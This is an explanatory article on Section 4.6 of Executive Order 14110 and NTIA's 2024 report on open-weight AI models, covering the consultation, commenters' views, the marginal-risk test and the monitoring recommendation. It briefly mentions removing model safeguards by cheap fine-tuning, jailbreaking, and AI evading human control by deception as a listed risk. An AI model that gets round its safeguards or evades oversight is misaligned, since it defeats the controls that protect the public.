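# Executive Order 14110's order to NTIA on open-weight AI models, and how it was delivered

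## What the order told NTIA to do, and by when

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the US Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about powerful AI models that anyone can download and to send him a report with recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, carried out the work. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. It advised the government to monitor such models and, for the time being, not to restrict them.

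Section 4.6, which contains NTIA's assignment, fills less than a page of a very large order. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, a commentary that the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote the day after the signing, puts the order's length at about 20,000 words. Alex Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-society group in Washington, said at an event that her organisation had counted more than 160 work streams in the order (transcribed in CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process*, 2024).

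### Model weights, and what happens when a developer publishes them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Its weights, a very large set of numbers inside the model, determine what comes out. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on many examples and adjusting the numbers until it does what the developer wants.

A closed model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The model behind ChatGPT is the best-known example. If the developer lets the public download the weights, the model is open-weight. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI had all released open-weight models by the time NTIA published its report, though not always their most advanced ones.

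People who have a model's weights can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. NTIA noted that fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. People can use it to teach a model a language that its developer left out, or to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests and then share the altered version. Users get past the safeguards of closed models too, either by "jailbreaking" (wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse) or by fine-tuning through the programming interface where the developer offers that. But the developer of a closed model can screen what users send in and add safety data to the fine-tuning, defences that don't work reliably once the weights are public.

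The developer also cannot see how people use the model, because anyone with good enough hardware, owned or rented, can run an open-weight model without sending the developer any data. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want this privacy, since it keeps confidential records in-house, but it also protects users who are planning fraud.

Finally, the developer cannot take the weights back. A hosting site can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. In *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, EleutherAI's head of policy, Aviya Skowron, recalled some ill-advised uses of the laboratory's models around 2021 and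 2022. The remedies were takedowns by the hosting site Hugging Face and public ridicule of the people responsible, neither of which would do much against someone working in secret.

### The dispute of 2023

By the end of 2023 the industry had split over whether to publish weights. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, reported on the launch that December of the AI Alliance, a group led by Meta and IBM that argued for open development, against the position of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had conceded in April that companies have commercial reasons to stay closed, but in the longer term he worried that a system that had learned to set up its own biological laboratory would be too dangerous to release. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, thought the models of the day were already risky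 because they could increase election disinformation. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would concentrate control of AI in their hands, and IBM's head of government affairs called the tactic regulatory capture.

In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023), the Assistant Secretary of Commerce who ran NTIA, repeated a venture capitalist's line that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project". He also cited the opposing concern that a handful of companies would control the most important models.

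People disagreed partly because they had different models in mind. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the CDT audience that the models then available added little to what a person could find with Google. Many of those who feared open release were thinking of later models. She also questioned how much the history of open-source software could settle the debate. Publishing software code lets outsiders find and patch flaws, which on balance has favoured defenders. Flaws in an AI model may be just as easy to find and exploit but much harder to repair.

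The text of the order does not say why Biden chose a study over a rule. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licences for AI models, and others wanted to hold developers liable for harmful uses. Narayanan and colleagues argued that serious enough liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights, and they were relieved that the order included neither licensing nor liability. Six weeks after the signing, Davidson, the official assigned the study, said in Axios' *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023) that he was glad "no one jumped to one conclusion or the other". His remark explains well why NTIA welcomed the choice, but it is weak evidence of why the White House made it.

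### Which models Section 4.6 covers

Section 4.6 does not cover every downloadable model. It concerns "dual-use foundation models", a term the administration defined in Section 3(k) of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes technology with both civilian and military applications. To meet the definition, a model must have all of these features:

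- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from the patterns in raw data, without labels that people have added);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that the order also calls weights;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

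The order lists three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful offensive hacking through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation. The words "such as" come before the list, so other serious dangers also count.

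A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. An exception for such models would be hard to justify when the weights are open, because users can remove the safeguards. Under the wording on easy modification, a model that is harmless at release also counts if a little fine-tuning would make it dangerous.

The size requirement, however, narrows the definition. NTIA read "tens of billions" as a floor of 10 billion parameters. Travis Hall, the NTIA official who oversaw the work, said at the CSIS event in March 2024 that some existing models did fit the definition, "but there are not many". NTIA came to see the floor as a limitation, because many capable open-weight models were smaller and better training methods were letting small new models match older, larger ones.

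The order does not define "widely available", the other half of the phrase. The administration gave only one example, weights that someone has publicly posted on the internet. In its request for public comment (Federal Register, 2024), NTIA acknowledged that "openness" and "wide availability" had no clear definition or consensus.

The wording avoided an argument about "open source". In software, that term has a settled meaning, which includes the freedom to use the code for any purpose. AI developers often publish weights under licences that restrict use, and keep the training code and data to themselves. One panellist at the CDT event called the new phrase "quite elegant" for avoiding the problem. But Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the commentary on the order, pointed out that the risks of misuse arise as soon as the weights are released, while some of the benefits, such as checking a model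 for bias or finding out what data went into it, also require the code and the data. A study confined to weights would therefore cover most of the risks but only some of the benefits.

### The text, clause by clause

The section opens with the statement that when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are widely available, "there can be substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". The only risk listed in that statement is the removal of safeguards.

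Biden addressed the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, then Gina Raimondo, "acting through" the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information. That official runs NTIA, so the agency got the job even though its name doesn't appear in the section. The Secretary of Commerce had to consult the Secretary of State. This duty and the 270-day limit apply to both tasks because they are in the sentence that introduces the tasks.

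Task (a) was a public consultation with companies, academics, civil society and other interested parties. Its subject was broad: the risks and benefits of these models, their "other implications", and suitable policy and regulatory approaches. Within that, NTIA had to ask about three matters in particular:

- the risks that arise when people fine-tune the models or remove their safeguards;
- the benefits to AI innovation and research, including research into AI safety and risk management;
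- voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that could manage the risks and make the most of the benefits.

Task (b) was a report to the President on the benefits, risks and implications of the models, with "policy and regulatory recommendations". NTIA had to hold the consultation first and base the report on the input it received. For the report, the Secretary also had to consult the heads of other relevant agencies, but could choose which ones.

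### What the section left out

Section 4.6 required NTIA to submit its report to the President, but not to publish it. This looks like a choice, or at least a difference in drafting, because other sections of the order did require publication. Section 4.3 required the Treasury to issue a "public report" on AI and the cybersecurity of banks, and Section 5.2 required the President's science advisers to make their report on AI in research publicly available.

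The order also did not commit the President to acting on NTIA's advice. Section 4.6 requires nothing after the report, whereas Section 4.3, on critical infrastructure, has the Department of Homeland Security write safety guidelines and then has White House officials coordinate steps to make them mandatory. NTIA could not have made its recommendations mandatory itself because, as the trade publication CIO Dive noted, it has no regulatory authority. If it had recommended a ban on releasing certain weights, Congress or another part of the government would have had to impose it.

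Section 4.2 of the same order, by contrast, imposed a binding duty on companies. In it, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry for the national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. The companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Even this section only required companies to report information. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) that the requirement "doesn't limit what they can develop."

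In practice, the reporting requirement in Section 4.2 barely affected open-weight models. Until Commerce set its own criteria, it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). Narayanan and colleagues observed that every open model released up to then fell well below the higher threshold, and that a person who fine-tuned one would have nothing to register. The order therefore required reports from developers of the largest models, most of which were closed, and told the government to study the open ones.

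Section 4.6 was a presidential instruction that used the word "shall" to direct a cabinet department to act. But the Biden Administration made the whole order subject to available funds, and added in Section 13 that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If NTIA had delivered nothing, the President could have complained, but a company or campaign group could not have sued. Narayanan and colleagues warned that compliance remained to be seen. They had in mind a 2020 order that told agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI, a much easier task that had produced uneven and inadequate results three years later.

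### The deadline

The 270 days run from "the date of this order", which is 30 October 2023, rather than from 1 November, when the Federal Register printed it. The report was therefore due on Friday, 26 July 2024, four days before the date on the published version.

People at the time gave only the month of the deadline. Davidson told the CSIS audience in March 2024 that the report was "due in July" and called the deadline very tight. The order set no separate date for the consultation, so NTIA could choose when to open it and how long to keep it open, as long as it left enough time to read the responses, consult the State Department and the other agencies, and write the report.

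## The public consultation of early 2024

NTIA began consulting before it published any questions. On 13 December 2023, 44 days after the signing, it launched the work at the CDT event in Washington. It also began a series of listening sessions that month. NTIA (2023) promised a formal request for comment early in 2024. CDT had pressed the White House to move fast on AI and civil rights, but on open models it thought the administration was right to act "carefully and deliberately". CDT later organised a two-hour session for civil-society groups. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, took part and described the session in *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI*.

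NTIA's chief counsel signed the request for comment on 20 February 2024. NTIA announced it the next day (NTIA, 2024), and the Federal Register printed it on 26 February, 119 days after the order. The public had 30 days to comment, until 27 March. That left NTIA 121 days to read the comments and write the report.

NTIA counted two public events in its report. These were very probably the CDT launch and a panel at CSIS on 21 March, six days before comments closed. Much of the CSIS discussion was about national security. The moderator, Gregory Allen, asked whether publishing weights might give China in software what American export controls on chips were meant to deny it in hardware. Steve Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a former National Security Council official, described a study by his institute that compared six kinds of risk across seven levels of access to a model,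 from fully closed to fully open. The study found that greater openness did not raise every kind of risk, and that it lowered one.

Commerce Secretary Raimondo also moderated a roundtable while the comment period was open. According to the Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* (2024), the guests included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and Stanford's centre for foundation models.

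On 5 April NTIA (2024) reported that it had received 332 written comments. It later quoted dozens of them in the endnotes to its report. Those quotations show who held which view, but because they are a selection, they don't show how opinion divided across all 332 comments.

### What NTIA asked

The request contained nine groups of questions with 39 lettered sub-questions. The topics included definitions, risks, benefits, technical safeguards, business effects and the role of government, and in the last group NTIA asked what it had missed. Commenters did not have to answer every question. NTIA also invited comments on models outside the order's definition.

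NTIA asked how many people must hold a model's weights before the weights count as "widely available", and offered 10,000 entities and a million as possible cut-offs. Any such number has a weakness, since a single holder can pass the file to everyone else. Hugging Face pointed out that people share weights privately and over peer-to-peer networks as well as on public platforms. GitHub, which hosts software and some models, said that most things posted online stay obscure, so availability depends on whether people find the file and whether platforms spread it.

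Many commenters wanted NTIA to stop dividing models into open and closed. Google and Intel described a gradient of access, as did the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. The trade association SIIA (2024) agreed and warned policymakers not to stretch "dual-use foundation model" to cover models whose dangers were only theoretical.

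NTIA also asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. If the lag is predictable, the leading closed models give the government a preview of what anyone will be able to download later. The estimates NTIA received did not agree:

| Commenter | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years, from benchmark scores |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 months to 1 year behind OpenAI's models |
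| Stability AI | About 28 months for GPT-2, but 8 to 10 months for GPT-3.5 |
| Meta | No general estimate possible |
| EleutherAI | Hard to predict, because it depends on funding |

Stability AI, which publishes image and language models, offered its figures to show that the gap was closing. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-2 is an awkward starting point because OpenAI itself published that model's weights in 2019. EleutherAI raised a stronger objection, that a handful of rich backers pay for most large open models and the gap could grow again if they lost interest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, suggested asking developers directly about their models and release plans, but doubted they would be willing to answer.

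NTIA also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights already released, at what cost and how reliably. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, called release irreversible. That shifts attention to publication and to the sites that host the files. NTIA asked whether those sites should refuse models that fail certain safety standards, and who should write the standards. GitHub favoured monitoring what spreads on such platforms and responding according to the risk.

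NTIA also asked whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would remain a useful measure of risk, especially for open weights. A model well below the threshold could later become dangerous through fine-tuning, and NTIA noted in the request that fine-tuning was taking less and less computation.

### The case for protecting openness

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, took one of the firmest positions, arguing that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the added risks and that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". It saw the biggest risks as those a ban would pose to productivity, science and competition. The Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from libertarian principles.

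Support for openness extended well beyond companies with a commercial interest in it. In a joint letter dated 25 March, nearly 50 civil-society organisations and academics, including Public Knowledge, urged Raimondo to protect openness and transparency in AI. They argued that open models let small businesses and people from more diverse communities build with AI, and that scientists find them cheaper to use and easier to fine-tune.

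Much of the case for open weights rests on competition. Most firms cannot afford to train a large model, but a firm that downloads the weights avoids that cost. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, added that open models make it cheaper to change suppliers. A company that has built its product around one developer's programming interface may have to rebuild that product to switch, while a company with its own copy of the weights can move them to another cloud provider.

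Some supporters of open models questioned how much they would help competition. The American Civil Liberties Union and two other civil-rights groups noted that open models can compete only if someone can run them at scale, and that nothing obliges the big cloud companies to host them. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the commentary on the order, and his colleagues thought open weights would help competition among firms that build on models but were unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. Mozilla warned that large companies have long profited from open technology without reinvesting in the communities that made it.

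The other main argument for open weights was that they help research. IBM told NTIA that without access to the weights, outsiders are severely limited in evaluating a model. EleutherAI quoted researchers at Google, which has its own models, who had written that a study of what language models memorise "would not have been possible" without EleutherAI's public data and models.

RAND thought that structured access could provide many of the same benefits with less risk. Under this arrangement, the developer keeps the weights and lets researchers or businesses use the model through a controlled interface. CSET pointed out that academic laboratories make most of the AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, and that many of them lack the time, money and equipment to run such an interface. Requiring structured access would therefore burden these laboratories much more than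 a company like OpenAI.

Openness also had some support inside the government. In a response dated May 2024, after the public deadline, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished deliberate misuse from harms that the organisation running a model does not want, such as a security flaw in a model that a power company relies on. For the unwanted harms, CISA expected responsibly developed open models to do better on the whole than models the public cannot audit.

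### The case for testing first

The more cautious commenters whom NTIA quoted mostly asked for conditions on release, not a ban. OpenAI gave the most concrete example of what a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. It had worked with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI would not have seen them.

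OpenAI's example of the hackers is a real case, which much of this debate lacks, but the advantage lasts only while the hackers have no comparable model to switch to. RAND made a related point about foreign governments, saying that Washington should work out which countries could build equally capable models before trying to control open ones. OpenAI did not press its example as far as it might have. It asked for more sophisticated decisions about whether and how to release powerful models, and acknowledged that scholars disagree about how likely catastrophic risks are and how soon they might arrive.

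The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited Evo, a model trained on DNA, to show how a developer's precautions can fail. Evo came out in February 2024 with public weights. Less than a month later, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. Scientists use these viruses in gene therapy, so this was not an attempt to make a weapon. But the example shows that leaving a dangerous ability out of a model offers little protection once other people can train it further.

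Anthony Barrett, who works on AI risk management, proposed staged release. A developer would first offer the model through a secure interface and wait to see whether serious harms appeared. It would publish the weights only when it was confident enough in its risk management. Waiting would catch some problems, but the Evo example shows a gap in the plan. Users of a secure interface get the model more or less as its developer built it, so a trial period without serious harms is poor evidence of what people will do once they have the weights. Before deciding whether to publish them, the developer would have to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks itself, as an attacker would.

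Some of the clearest evidence of harm concerned models outside Section 4.6. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, reported that offenders were already using open models to make sexual images of children. The Future Society, a policy group, cited nonconsensual pornography of real people made with offshoots of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's largest version had 3 billion parameters and Evo has 7 billion, both below the 10 billion that NTIA took as the minimum for Section 4.6.

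### Agreement on marginal risk, and disagreement about proof

The most widely supported idea was to base policy on marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues defined as the extent to which open models increase risk compared with closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group asked for the same comparison. The working group, made up of researchers and policy experts, wanted federal agencies to carry out and fund such assessments. CDT proposed also comparing open models with smaller models that carry similar risks and would be much harder to control.

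NTIA had taken up the idea of marginal risk before the comments closed. At the CSIS event, Davidson called its importance one thing "we've already learned". On the same panel, EleutherAI's Aviya Skowron explained that open models had to be assessed separately for each risk, because each has its own baseline and its own remedies. People can already do some harmful things easily without AI and others hardly at all, so a model might add almost nothing to one danger and a lot to another. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who developed the marginal risk test, concluded that open models did add to the risk of intimate images being made without consent.

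The commenters agreed on the test but disagreed on policy, because they differed over what to do when nobody has the measurements. GitHub argued that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. BSA, a software trade association, wanted policymakers to consider specific measures only as they came to understand the marginal risk better. Johns Hopkins also accepted the test, but pointed out that the few small studies of AI and biological weapons had not examined models deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature. The lack of evidence from those studies is therefore not very reassuring. Johns Hopkins wanted the government to prepare export controls that it could use if the risk became real, but did not ask for them to be imposed immediately.

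This is much closer to GitHub's position than the public quarrel of 2023 suggests. Both opposed restrictions for the time being, but they differed on how much the government should prepare in advance. The Partnership on AI raised the strongest objection to waiting, which concerns recall. If the first solid proof of danger comes from a model that people have already downloaded, a restriction can only apply to later models.

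### Is publishing weights protected speech?

Several commenters argued that the First Amendment might limit the government's power to restrict the publication of model weights. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. If publishing weights is speech, a licensing scheme or a ban would face that test.

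Several comments discussed whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s dispute over export controls on encryption, federal judges in California treated a mathematician's source code as protected expression. The law professor G.S. Hans told NTIA that AI companies might rely on the case to challenge export restrictions on weights. Mozilla thought a similar argument could cover the sharing of weights, and CDT spent several pages of its comment on the subject. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued more directly that the First Amendment constrains the government's power to limit the publication and use of open models. It compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer reads, and claimed a protected interest in publishing them.

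Eight days after comments closed, Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) rejected the analogy between weights and source code, arguing that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. The Abundance Institute's comparison of weights to object code tends to support his argument, since people can't readily read object code either. But the distinction doesn't always hold, because researchers also publish weights for other researchers to study, and the file is then part of what they are communicating.

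NTIA left the question to the courts, but it thought that a restriction based on something non-expressive, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would meet fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

Legal writers have since disagreed about whether the First Amendment protects language models, and about whether to focus on the models themselves or their outputs. An essay in Lawfare makes the broadest claim, that language models are themselves "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it concedes that the point is contestable. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, makes the opposing case, starting from the outputs. ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to identify a person who holds that opinion. The essay still allows that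 some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, defends the outputs on other grounds, arguing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. These arguments would help a company facing a law on what its chatbot may tell people, but they don't establish a right to publish model weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the legal risks of licensing AI models, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

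In October 2026, Vagle (2026) wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it was still unclear whether weights are speech. He advised building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway.

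## What the report found and recommended

### The test for marginal risk

NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test that many commenters had favoured, but made it stricter than the version Bommasani and colleagues had proposed. A risk counts as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from all of these:

- closed models;
- other technology, such as search engines, and AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters;
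- open-weight models that people can already download.

NTIA applied the same comparisons to benefits.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a large model that writes convincing phishing emails. If closed chatbots write equally good ones for anyone who asks, publishing the weights adds no marginal risk. If the closed chatbots refuse, the assessor has to check whether a small model could write them, and then whether a large model already on the Internet could. The new model adds marginal risk only if none of these models can match it.

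NTIA included already published weights in its comparison because nobody can recall them, so a restriction works best on models that have not been released. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none of them adds much marginal risk, no matter how much the total risk has risen, and NTIA's test has no step for adding up these small increases. NTIA did caution that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

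NTIA admitted that risks meeting all its conditions are hard to assess. Researchers mostly study already released models, and their results provide a baseline but can't measure what the next model will add. NTIA warned that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. As a partial solution, it proposed monitoring the leading closed models, because it expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years.

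### Findings on risks and benefits

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA judged in July 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help than a person could find on the Internet. An endnote named one possible exception, AlphaFold, which is Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. NTIA was less confident about future models, especially any trained on confidential or specially selected weapons data. It distinguished language models, which mostly pass on existing information, from biological design tools, which can produce new information. With either kind of model, making the weapon would still take equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA did not know how much easier it would be to alter an open model to help with such weapons than to jailbreak a future closed one.

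Altering an open model was cheap. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safeguards from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without degrading its performance.

NTIA thought that open models might help cyberattackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deceptions. It cited a report that Llama 2 had helped criminals steal employees' login details. But hackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and some might see no reason to change their methods. Open models also help defenders, because a company can fine-tune one to detect threats without sending sensitive data to an outside supplier. NTIA called the marginal risk unclear and expected it to depend on the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill.

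The order had also listed evading human control as a dangerous ability. NTIA addressed this in an endnote, calling the risk speculative because AI agents in July 2024 could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own.

NTIA observed that many American open-weight models were then more advanced than most closed models built abroad. A hostile government could download one, save the cost of training its own and put the model to military use, which would undercut American export controls on chips. But foreign developers who build on American models also have less reason to create or adopt rival models, which gives the United States more influence over how people use AI. NTIA did not know how much American open models were helping foreign armed forces. It also noted that the state-backed hackers OpenAI had reported used closed models. NTIA took this as a sign, though OpenAI had not,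 that keeping weights private doesn't keep such people away from AI.

NTIA was most definite about the risk from sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that open models added risk beyond that of closed models and older technology, because people could fine-tune them on pictures of a real person and then produce unlimited realistic images at little or no cost. The volume of images could overwhelm the police and platforms' safety teams.

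That finding does not pass NTIA's three-part test, because small, already published models such as Stable Diffusion were causing the harm. For the same reason, it gave little support for restricting the large models that Section 4.6 covered, and NTIA warned that a poorly designed restriction would miss these images. For social harms, NTIA used a looser definition, close to the one Bommasani and colleagues had proposed.

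NTIA was more doubtful about political deepfakes, and thought the large open models available at the time might not make them much worse. Someone had already used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024.

On competition, NTIA, like Bommasani and colleagues, expected open weights to help mainly the companies that build on models. The obstacle for companies that want to train the most advanced models is computing power. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI processors in 2024, while the proposed National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power, had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA saw a risk that open weights would make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and talent.

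NTIA accepted that open weights help research and outside audits, but noted that a lack of computing power or training data could still hold researchers back.

Taking all this together, NTIA could not say whether the marginal risks outweighed the marginal benefits, either overall or within the separate areas.

### Three options

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

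Restrictions could include bans, export controls, licences or a compulsory staged release. They might keep dangerous models from terrorists and rival states. They would also make advanced AI harder for outsiders to examine, slow research into its safety and push investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing comparable weights, the danger would remain. NTIA conceded that restrictions on particular classes of model might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

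Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and learn which risks were real, while people continued to benefit from open models. Its main drawback was cost. Companies, especially small ones, might also have to pay for reporting, which could expose their trade secrets. NTIA warned that a badly run scheme could use a lot of public money without reducing the risks much.

The government could also leave the matter to industry, or go further and promote open models through subsidies and its own purchasing. The web version of NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter cites a precedent for leaving it to industry, the Clinton administration's 1997 advice that governments should encourage the Internet industry to regulate itself. This approach would put the smallest burden on developers, and promoting openness might help universities regain some of the ground they had lost to companies in AI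 research. But NTIA thought the government would find it harder to understand the risks or prepare for them, and that active promotion might make some of them worse.

NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models, along with some measures to promote them, such as subsidies. It found the evidence insufficient either to conclude definitively that restrictions were warranted or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It therefore advised the government not to restrict the weights "at this time" but to keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

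NTIA's main reason for not acting sooner was that a ban would deprive researchers and regulators of evidence, since they learn about open models by using them. This is a good argument against a general ban but a weaker one against a narrow ban, which would leave most open models available for study.

Davidson said that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and that the report took "a more balanced view" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*).

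### How the monitoring would work

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and, if necessary, act on it.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence by encouraging audits of AI models and, where it had the legal power, requiring them. The most useful audits would be of closed models that were ahead of the open ones, because they would show what open models might soon be able to do. NTIA expected the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, to run some of these tests. It also wanted the government to decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights, and to make the results as public as possible. Agencies would also do their own research and fund research outside government.

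The government would also keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose:

- one or more indicators, such as a model's ability to act on its surroundings or the availability of a dangerous material;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of possible responses for when the indicators reach their thresholds.

Officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. If the runway is a year, the government has about a year to notice the danger, decide what to do and put a restriction into effect.

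The runway gives warning of a new capability only if a closed model reaches it before open models do. That assumption is reasonable for general-purpose chatbots but less so for biological design tools, many of which come from academic laboratories that publish their work. NTIA said that closed models should not be the only leading indicator, but it did not propose a separate runway for these tools.

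NTIA said the government should consider intervening once risks cross thresholds at which "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy read this as a relatively high standard. The strongest response would keep a model from the public altogether, while a milder one would let people use it through a website or programming interface but not download it. NTIA suggested that the government might use existing export-control law for some restrictions or ask Congress for new powers, but did not examine the legal authority in detail.

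NTIA thought that in many cases the most effective measures would target something other than the model's weights. For example, if a model helps people make a dangerous object, the government can control the materials. Better email filters can stop phishing messages regardless of which model wrote them.

### The worked example in the appendix

NTIA illustrated the scheme with the risk that AI models would let more people make a weapon, and so raise the chance of an attack by someone inside the country. The two indicators in the example are how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. Testers would first try to get such help from the most advanced open and closed models, and specialists would then judge how much the models had added.

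The table below shows the possible responses for each combination of the two answers. "Models" means restricting specific classes of model, both open weights and access to closed ones. "Materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data, such as biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
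|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or Internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
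| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with a language model's help, using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. If only someone with a doctorate could do it, the grid suggests restricting the materials alone. If the model could guide an average person but the materials were already heavily regulated, the only option left would be to restrict the models.

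NTIA offered the grid as a template for making decisions, not as proposed policy. The responsible agency could decline to recommend any of the responses, and specialists would have to set the actual thresholds. The grid also doesn't separate open models from closed ones, so before restricting open weights in particular, an agency would still have to show that publishing them added to the danger.

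### Two weaknesses NTIA acknowledged

The government was not ready to do what NTIA recommended because it lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from these models and respond to them effectively. NTIA therefore made building that capacity a large part of its advice. Building it would require technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers, as well as access to models that companies kept private. When Axios (2024) asked Davidson whether the government would get its information through compulsory reporting, he replied that the report did not impose requirements. He hoped for more voluntary sharing and expected the AI Safety Institute to soon supply much of the data, but said that requirements might eventually be necessary.

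The order's other weakness was that it used parameter counts to decide which models mattered. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after Biden signed the order, has 8 billion parameters, too few to meet the definition. Yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and does meet the definition, on several standard tests. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA accepted numerical limits as a first filter, but wanted officials also to consider factors such as a model's training data, measured abilities and number of users.

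### Reactions

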